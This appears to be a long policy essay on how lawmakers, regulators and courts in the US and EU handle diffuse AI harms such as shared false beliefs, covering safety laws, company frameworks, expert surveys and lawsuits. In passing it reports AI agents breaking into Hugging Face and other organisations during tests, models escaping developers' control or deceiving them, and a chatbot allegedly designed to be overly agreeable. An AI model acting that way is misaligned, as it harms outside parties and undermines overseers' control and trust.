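New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition in its amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and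 for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The organised-interests view can explain why companies got a weaker law even on the harms that legislators fear most. A later bill would make the state set minimum standards for companies' plans, but it was still in committee in May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

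Federal law could override both Acts. The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed RAISE days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to replace them, though the draft was to leave state child-safety laws alone. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and New York still finished its amendments. Another possibility was for Congress to adopt California's rules nationally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to catch violations.

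Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so these Acts don't show that American states always regulate catastrophe first. Bias, discrimination and deception are often diffuse harms, though a person who has lost a job or a loan can usually be identified.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It defines systemic risk to include foreseeable damage to "the society as a whole". In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and freedom of information.

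The code lists features that help make a risk systemic, such as wide reach, speed, and damage that is hard to reverse. If hundreds of millions of people picked up the same errors from one chatbot, the risk would have a very wide reach but would probably build up slowly. A company could add this risk to its own list, but the code's list of four risks doesn't require it to. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

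### Laws for victims with names

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. Seven weeks later, California passed a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured users sue. New York had already passed a similar law, which took effect in November 2025.

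The law came somewhat less quickly than it seems, because a California senator had introduced the bill in January 2025, before Raine's death. Like the drug bill of 1938, it was ready when the news made it urgent. Legislators also didn't know whether chatbots raised the overall suicide rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Talking to a chatbot may have made some of them safer and others less safe, but nobody had measured the net effect.

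Sexual deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people, quickly led to a federal law. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. She and her mother then campaigned for a law. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

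In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The European Commission opened an investigation within weeks. It had proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act in November 2025, and legislators now added a ban on AI systems for making such images. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes negotiator Michael McNamara saying that such apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The law became final in July 2026, and the ban applies from December. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the ban one of the package's most immediate measures. The same package postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Biased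 screening does real harm, but that harm usually shows up only in statistics.

### Laws about belief

The EU has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. To apply the ban, a regulator must show that a system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that people made a different decision as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. A chatbot that tricked patients into stopping their medicine might meet all these conditions. A chatbot that secretly nudged its users' opinions on basic income, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, probably would not, because a slight change of opinion may not lead to any decision, and many people would not consider it a harm.

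The EU code's harmful manipulation risk does not depend on anyone making a decision. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. This is the closest any of these rules comes to protecting collective belief, but it leaves out most of the ways AI could damage it because they are unplanned, such as when a million people pick up the same error, readers stop checking, or a newspaper closes. The code requires companies to assess and limit the risk, and they write the assessments themselves. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) asked the Commission to name concrete threats to elections, such as fake voice calls that discourage people from voting. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies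 that signed the code were still discussing how to identify such scenarios.

The EU's labelling duty applies whether or not content does harm. Providers must mark AI-generated sound, pictures, video and text in a form that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Those who publish deepfakes must also disclose them, as must those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human editor has reviewed it (Usercentrics). Labels show where content came from, not whether it is true, so a false article written by a person needs no label.

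American lawmakers have acted quickly on election deepfakes, but courts have struck down some of their laws. Two days before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. Within 18 days, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law against unwanted calls in artificial voices also covered AI voices. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a ban on deceptive election deepfakes that September. A federal judge blocked it 15 days later and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a law requiring platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with the federal law that shields them from liability for users' posts. Around half the states have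 some law on election deepfakes, and X has sued over Minnesota's.

The rule on calls depended on consent and the use of an artificial voice. California's ban depended on whether a video would deceive voters, so it also threatened satire. This difference fits the restraint view well.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | $1 million per violation | In force |
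| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Large-scale risk to health, safety, rights or society | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California companion chatbot law | Suicidal thoughts, or a user known to be a minor | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | In force |
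| TAKE IT DOWN Act | An intimate image of an identifiable person | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child | In force |
| EU ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | An intimate image of a real person | 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Applies from December 2026 |
| EU ban on manipulative systems | A distorted decision and significant harm | The same | In force |
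| EU labelling duty | Any AI-generated content | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California election deepfake ban | Deceptive content about a candidate or election | Damages | Struck down in 2025 |

### What the companies' own policies cover

AI companies also write safety policies that name the model abilities that would make them add safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, covered four kinds of risk, including persuasion. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version, in April 2025.

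Under OpenAI's new criteria, a risk stays on the list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion fails the last criterion almost by definition, because it happens gradually and people can change their minds back. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

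In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold to the third version of its framework for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm would be expected to result. The threshold still excludes mild influence on everyday opinions.

Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. Google may therefore have made its promise on manipulation enforceable, though a court would first have to decide whether the Act covers parts of a framework that go beyond the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's usage rules on persuasion are not part of its framework. In Europe, however, OpenAI has signed the code, so it still has to assess the risk it dropped from its own list.

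### Two quick responses to events that injured nobody

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Fortune reported the same month that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles showed 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in those additional crashes.

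This case partly supports the attention view, but a regulator can have good reasons to stop a car that drives into a construction site, whatever its average record. Waymo calculated the 82 percent figure itself, and it covers all of the company's driving, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The state also let the cars keep running on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from.

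The other response followed break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During tests, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face and three other organisations. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine on 2 August, and by mid-October it had sent both companies requests for information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

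The AI Act exempts research and development, so whether it covers tests is disputed. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model escapes and affects the European market, citing Hugging Face's European customers. As in Romania, officials could move quickly because the law already existed.

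California's law probably would not have required anyone to report these break-ins. An incident counts only if someone is killed or injured, the harm meets the law's definition of a catastrophe, or a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Even a concentrated harm can therefore be too small for a law written for disasters.

### Whether experts think catastrophe is more serious

Perhaps legislators concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks because these are worse than false beliefs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check. Between September and November 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided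 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030.

In a scenario where governments and companies carry on as they are, false information scored an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, and weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49. Both were among the five most severe risks. The chance of catastrophe differed much more, at 12.8 percent for false information (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1) and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5), though the intervals overlap.

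The second measure partly justifies the legislators' choice. A law limited to catastrophes should start with the most likely ones, and by this estimate weapons or cyberattacks are about 1.6 times as likely as false information to cause a catastrophe. But experts also gave concentration of power an 18.0 percent chance of causing one, much closer to the figure for weapons than to the figure for false information, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE covers it. Severity therefore explains at most part of the gap in coverage. Biological weapons are also easier to define in a statute than false information or excessive power, whose definitions would be disputed at length.

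These scores depend heavily on the researchers' definition of catastrophe, which included both more than a million deaths and a global breakdown of truth and trust. Saeri and colleagues admit that such outcomes may not be equally bad, and that experts may picture a sudden attack more easily than a gradual change. Different experts rated different risks, and people who study misinformation may take it more seriously than others do. When all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6 percent chose the loss of a shared reality. The false information category also covers ordinary AI mistakes, so its score isn't an estimate of the danger that many people will make the same mistake.

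### Predictions for the end of 2028

Each view implies a testable prediction about rules on collective belief. The predictions below cover the US Congress, California, New York, the EU, Britain and Australia. They leave out China, which already regulates AI output to protect the state. A "rule on shared errors" here means a binding rule that requires AI providers to measure or reduce either mistakes repeated across many users or the narrowing of the answers people receive. None of the rules described above does this explicitly.

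| View | Prediction for 31 December 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Any rule on shared errors will have followed within a year of a widely reported disaster that such errors caused | A rule without such a disaster, or two such disasters and no rule |
| Organised interests | More of the six will have protected news publishers' income from AI than will have adopted a rule on shared errors | The reverse, against the AI companies' opposition |
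| Proof of cause | Any rule on shared errors will have followed a study that tracked them across a population for at least a year | A rule before any such study |
| Justified restraint | US courts will have blocked most of the bans on deceptive political deepfakes that they have ruled on, and the EU's labelling duty will still be in force | Courts upholding most of the bans, or the EU repealing the labelling duty |
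| Doubt | At least two of the six will have a rule on shared errors, with or without a disaster or a study | No such rule anywhere |

The dates are arbitrary, but without them a supporter of any view could say that its prediction had not come true yet. The most informative sequence would be a disaster before a good study, because the attention view then predicts a rule and the proof view does not. If neither comes and nobody passes a rule, the attention and proof views will both remain untested. There is already a little evidence for the interests view. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed that Google should let publishers keep their articles out of its AI summaries, and publishers had lobbied for this.

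### Grok's outbursts and the order against "woke" AI

Two scandals are tests of whether a sudden event leads to rules about what AI tells people. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

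These incidents had known dates and wide publicity, and in May a single change altered the answers of a chatbot with millions of users. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the Commission. The fastest legal response came from a Turkish court, which blocked some of Grok's posts after Grok insulted President Erdoğan. None of the six lawmakers passed a rule in response to the incidents. Within a week of the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

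Six months later the same chatbot began undressing people in photographs, and the EU passed a ban within about half a year. The company, product and platform were the same, so the different response must be due mostly to the harm. Women and parents could point to a particular picture, but nobody could point to a person whose beliefs Grok had damaged. The attention view predicts this result, but so does the restraint view, because nearly everyone agrees that fake nude pictures of real people are wrong, and banning them requires no official to judge a political claim. xAI had also corrected the earlier outbursts within days, which left less for a new rule to stop.

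The United States adopted a rule about AI and belief on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. Its main example was Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 had changed the race or sex of historical figures in the pictures it made. Google paused the feature within days, but the order came 17 months later, after a change of president. The order did not mention Grok's praise of Hitler two weeks before the signing. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows better than a simple link between shock and law.

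The order fits poorly with the proof view, because nobody had shown that Gemini's pictures changed what anyone believed about history. It also fits poorly with the restraint view, because it requires officials to decide which answers are neutral. Defenders can reply that a government may choose what it buys, and that the order leaves private customers free to use any model. That is fair, but companies usually sell much the same model to everybody, so a change they make to keep a federal contract may also reach the public.

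This case supports the sceptic's view the most, because the White House issued a rule about AI and belief before Congress had passed any law on catastrophic AI risk. But if officials consider a model neutral, the order does nothing about errors that millions of people share.

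## Governance tools for harms without identifiable victims

A law on errors that millions of people share would lack most of what usually prompts regulation. There might be no event to force a decision, no organised group to demand one, no way to prove what happened to a particular person, and no official whom most people would trust to say what is true. Regulators have faced all four obstacles before, mostly with pollution, medicines and banks, and some of their tools could apply to AI.

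### When no event forces a decision

The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit the total concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. States measure the air and must write a cleanup plan for any place above the limit. They must do this even if nobody has fallen ill and nobody has shown which factory or car the pollution came from. EPA's *Timeline of Lead (Pb) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* gives the limit for lead as 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and 0.15 from 2008.

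The EPA's limit on lead in air contributed little to the large fall in airborne lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* attributes most of the fall to the rules on new cars, which needed lead-free petrol. Emissions had already fallen about 40 percent by 1978, when the EPA set the limit because campaigners had sued. The agency did not list the places that exceeded the limit until 1991, after most of the fall.

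The second limit is a better example of regulation without a disaster. The Act requires the EPA to review each limit every five years, but by 2004 it had never completed a review for lead, although scientists had found harm at levels well below the limit. That year the Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued. According to WashU's *Federal court's decision an important victory in battle to protect public health*, the suit was also brought on behalf of Leslie and Jack Warden, who lived in the smelter town of Herculaneum. The EPA admitted that it had missed its duty and asked for a deadline of June 2009, while the coalition wanted a decision by May 2006. In its *Memorandum and Order* of September 2005, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the EPA had "blatantly disregarded" Congress and gave it until September 2008.

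The EPA issued the new limit that October. Only two small areas, with 4,664 residents in total, still exceeded the old limit, but 18 of the 111 counties with monitors exceeded the new one. The Herculaneum smelter closed at the end of 2013, after its owner decided not to pay for the pollution controls it needed. According to EPA figures, lead in the air was 75 percent lower in 2025 than in 2010, though the figures do not show how much of the drop the limit caused.

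A legal deadline that citizens had the right to enforce prompted regulation, as a disaster does in the attention view. It worked slowly, and only where someone was measuring. In 2008, at least 24 states had no lead monitors.

### What a regulator could measure about belief

A limit on the total requires a way to measure it. Polls already measure how many people hold a false belief, but they don't usually show whether people make the same mistakes for the same reason. Three other measures would come closer to capturing collective belief.

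One measure is the chance that two people who are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which researchers have already calculated for pairs of AI models. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with four options. In the first survey, 400 are wrong and divide evenly among the three wrong answers, so two wrong respondents picked at random agree about a third of the time. Five years later only 300 are wrong, but 240 of them choose the same wrong answer and 30 choose each of the others. Two wrong respondents now agree 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). An ordinary poll would show only that fewer people were wrong, while this measure would show that their answers had become about twice as likely to match.

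Regulators can also measure how concentrated people's sources of information are without deciding whether any answer is true. If three AI services supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of the answers people look up, the squares of those shares add up to 0.38, and dividing 1 by 0.38 gives the equivalent of about 2.6 equal sources. If the two smaller services run on the same underlying model, the result falls to 2.

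The third is how fast people drop an error after good evidence against it appears. If they correct a fifth of the remaining error each month, half of the original error is gone in about three months. If they correct a tenth, it takes between six and seven months. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that small harms can accumulate depends largely on this rate.

None of these figures could yet support a legal limit. The EPA chose its lead limit of 0.15 after reviewing studies that linked lead in the air to lead in children's blood, and blood lead to intelligence. No comparable studies link the uniformity of errors to bad decisions. Regulators would therefore have to require measurement years before they could set a limit.

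There is reason to begin measuring soon, because once nearly everybody uses the same few assistants, researchers will have no unexposed group left, as happened with lead, and will not know how varied people's errors used to be.

### Reports on a schedule, and laws written in advance

A standing body with a duty to report creates a regular occasion for a decision. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. It also required them to review the science at least every four years from 1990. The first review, in London, was already scheduled, and a panel of scientists had prepared the evidence for it. Countries agreed there to end production by 2000.

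For AI, such a body could publish the three measures every two years, and the legislature could require the government to reply within six months. The International AI Safety Report, which a large international panel of scientists first published in January 2025, already regularly reviews evidence on advanced AI, but no government has a duty to answer it. Even with a legal duty, a government can fail to act. Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* describes a July 2026 ruling against the EPA after the agency missed a deadline for its soot limit.

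Some harms eventually produce an event, and when they do, it helps to have a finished draft ready. Examples include the American drug law of 1938 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees mortgages and credit cards. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency of this kind in 2007, when bad loans were harming borrowers one household at a time. The financial crisis followed in 2008, and Congress created the bureau in 2010.

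Advance drafting can also help bad laws pass. Congress enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, with surveillance powers that officials had sought for years. A draft on AI and shared errors would be safer if its sponsors published it early and let opponents criticise it. They could also write in a trigger, so that the strictest duties took effect only when a published measure crossed a stated level. The legislature would then debate the level before anyone knew which companies would exceed it.

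In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes that governments prepare for large-scale harm from AI by adopting a portfolio of different rules that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and by continually experimenting to find out which work. He also argues that companies have little incentive to prevent diffuse harm to society because they do not bear the consequences.

### When nobody organised has a claim

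A tax can make companies bear some of that cost, and officials can collect it without waiting for a victim to complain. Each company pays in proportion to what it adds, even if its contribution does no noticeable harm. Britain began taxing unleaded petrol less than leaded in 1987 and later widened the gap. Drivers responded to the price, whatever they thought about lead, and unleaded petrol rose from about 1 percent of sales in 1988 to about a third in 1990.

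A tax needs a unit that officials can measure. They can measure lead in grams, but they have no such unit for false belief, and to tax false answers they would have to judge which answers are false. Governments could instead tax each AI answer that summarises a news article, whatever its accuracy, and give the money to news organisations. In the earlier example of the investigation into a city's water, 400,000 readers switched to an AI summary and the newspaper lost $8,000. A tax of two cents per summary would replace that income.

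The money would need to reach the right newsrooms. If the government divides it in proportion to the number of summaries, celebrity news will get more than local investigations. If officials choose the recipients, newspapers will have a reason to please them. In December 2024 Australia announced a charge on large platforms that shrinks if they make their own deals with publishers. This leaves fewer choices to officials but favours publishers with the best lawyers.

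The charge would have one political advantage because, in Mancur Olson's terms, it would turn a scattered loss into income for a small, organised group, which would then defend the charge. But it would not make the answers more accurate or varied, and it would slightly discourage people from using assistants that often correct their mistakes.

### When nobody can prove a single case

Rules that require testing before sale make the company provide evidence about a population, so no patient has to prove anything. In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, judged the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. More than 10,000 children were born with them worldwide, but only 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples.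 Kelsey's delay protected other American children, though nobody can identify them.

Testing new drugs also has statistical victims, the patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug but seldom know it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962.

An AI company could test a new model and its main competitors on the same large set of factual questions. Two models will sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance, but matches beyond the number expected by chance probably come from shared training data. A regulator could require companies to publish the number of excess matches and, later, to reduce it.

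Such a test measures the models but not their effect on people. The best studies of Fox News and Facebook relied on the fact that each happened to reach some places before others. A regulator could create the same kind of comparison deliberately by requiring a company to release a major new model a few months early in randomly chosen regions. Surveys could then compare people's knowledge, checking habits and shared errors in the two groups. Everyone in the later regions would have to wait, and people would find ways around the delay, but the comparison would make it possible to attribute population-wide effects to the model, which researchers studying lead had to wait half a century to do for lead.

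Outside audits check whether companies have done what they promised. They are usually weakened because the company chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

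The same reform would suit AI companies, which write their own assessments of manipulation risk under the EU code of practice, but only if auditors have something to measure that is as definite as smoke was in Gujarat. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test of shared errors and reported the result honestly, but it is much more a matter of opinion whether the company's precautions for "democracy" were adequate.

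### When nobody agrees who should judge the truth

Regulators can also limit how much any one source influences people, as American limits on media ownership did, without judging what it says. A similar limit in banking has lasted since 1994, when Congress barred a bank from buying another if the merged bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. But the law makes an exception for failing banks, and in 2023 JPMorgan Chase, already above the limit, bought First Republic. Such limits tend to weaken in a crisis, when the largest company may be the most willing buyer.

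Regulators could cap the share of the public's questions that one AI model answers. Choosing the number would be difficult because the share at which a mistaken AI could tip a real vote is unknown. In the example of 1,001 voters, that share was about 9 percent, which would make a cap copied from television's 39 percent far too loose, but the example assumed that voters were independent and almost evenly divided. A cap might also keep some people from using the most accurate model. And since models from different companies tend to make the same errors, breaking up one provider could leave people exposed to much the same mistakes.

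Public-service media add a source of information without restricting others. A public broadcaster with secure funding can cover subjects that do not attract advertisers, and an independent board is meant to prevent ministers from influencing its editors. In 2009 James Curran and colleagues compared public knowledge in four countries. About four-fifths of Danes and Finns, who had strong public television, knew that the Kyoto accords concerned climate change, compared with about two-fifths of Americans. The countries differ in many other ways, so broadcasting may explain only part of the gap.

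Public funding is vulnerable to politics. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion already approved for American public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money has since dissolved. A public AI model would face the same danger. Switzerland's federal universities released one, Apertus, in September 2025, with its training data open to inspection. A public model trained on the same internet text as other models might well repeat their errors, so governments may get more variety by paying for new reporting and research that any model can use.

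Where some judgment of truth is unavoidable, regulators can choose the judges so that no side controls them, as the Surgeon General did when he let the tobacco companies reject candidates for his 1964 committee. Community Notes, the system that X uses to add corrections to posts, does something similar with thousands of volunteers. It estimates each volunteer's rating of a note as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

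The last term accounts for the support a note gets because raters share its politics. The remaining support determines the note's helpfulness score, and X normally publishes the note if that score reaches 0.40. A note that only one side likes will usually fall short of that. Most proposed notes are never published, and corrections often appear after a post has spread.

A regulator could use this method to build a test of shared errors, including only questions whose answers people from opposing camps accept. The test would leave out the most divisive subjects, where errors may do the most damage, and miss any mistake that both camps make.

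### Why federal courts turn most of these victims away

In the United States, private lawsuits often do what regulatory agencies do in other countries, but federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. This means the plaintiff must have a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strictly the Supreme Court applies the first requirement. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report listed his name as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of warning. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of those warnings to businesses and kept the other 6,332 in its files.

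The Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 could recover damages. "No concrete harm, no standing," wrote Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He compared the other warnings to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Most of the people concerned had not shown that they knew about the warnings.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court held that 6,332 people with misleading alerts in their credit files could not sue for damages in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent those files to third parties. Someone who has picked up a slightly false belief from a chatbot is in a similar position, since they don't know about the error and it may never affect anything they do. A lawsuit over a less informed electorate would also fail, because federal courts reject grievances that everybody shares equally. Congress cannot easily solve the problem by giving every user a right to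 sue, since the 6,332 already had such a right under federal law and the Court held that it was not enough.

Defenders of the rule reasonably argue that it keeps judges out of disputes that belong to elected legislatures, but the leaded petrol case shows how long a legislature can leave such a dispute alone. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that state courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so companies may face the same claims there.

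### The suit to stop advanced AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely mainly on California's law against unfair business practices, and they also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

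The choice of court matters. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. That argument would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". But California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna after spending staff time on the effects of Aetna's policy.

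Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: AI that improves itself, the development of general or superhuman AI, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. None of these concerns what people believe. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) likewise emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks. The campaigners could have focused on any harm from AI, and they picked those that could lead to the most dramatic events.

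The same legal route might work for epistemic harm. A library, school or newsroom that had spent staff time correcting an AI error for hundreds of people could point to that cost, as the doctors' association did. It would also need to show that the error resulted from an unfair or unlawful business practice, which is harder. The law provides for court orders and refunds but not damages.

No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November. A judge may well decide that legislators should determine whether to stop an entire industry's research. The suit could still push the companies to disclose documents, as the tobacco cases did.

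### Suits by states, public nuisance and fraud

State attorneys general can sue without finding an injured person, because state consumer laws usually let them seek penalties for deceptive conduct itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states that it makes no federal claims, which helps keep the case in state court. A deliberate violation in Florida carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and since ChatGPT has millions of users there, the total could be very large.

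In October, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about safety and designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states and their lawyers had experience with similar cases. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta, and Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

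Florida's complaint comes closer to addressing epistemic harm than the nonprofits' suit does. It alleges that users have "lost critical thinking skills" and that teenagers have suffered cognitive decline. It also cites the European broadcasters' test of AI answers about the news, and argues that advertisements for ChatGPT did not disclose that it makes mistakes. But the state spends many more pages on named people, including Adam Raine and the victims of a shooting at Florida State University, evidently because it expects a judge to find their cases more persuasive.

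The suit has already had an effect. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, but OpenAI said after the request that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

The American privacy organisation EPIC notes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the state also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road. It suits diffuse harm because the government sues for the community without having to trace each victim's loss.

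Lawsuits over lead paint show the strength and limits of public nuisance law. Ten Californian cities and counties sued paint companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The cities and counties did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion, an appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But Rhode Island's supreme court overturned a similar verdict in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children.

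That objection would be weaker against most AI companies. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the chatbot's answers and can change the model quickly. The objection would still protect developers who release a model for download, since they cannot take it back. The harder question is whether the public has a legal right to accurate common knowledge. No American court has recognised one, and a judge who did so would be close to regulating speech.

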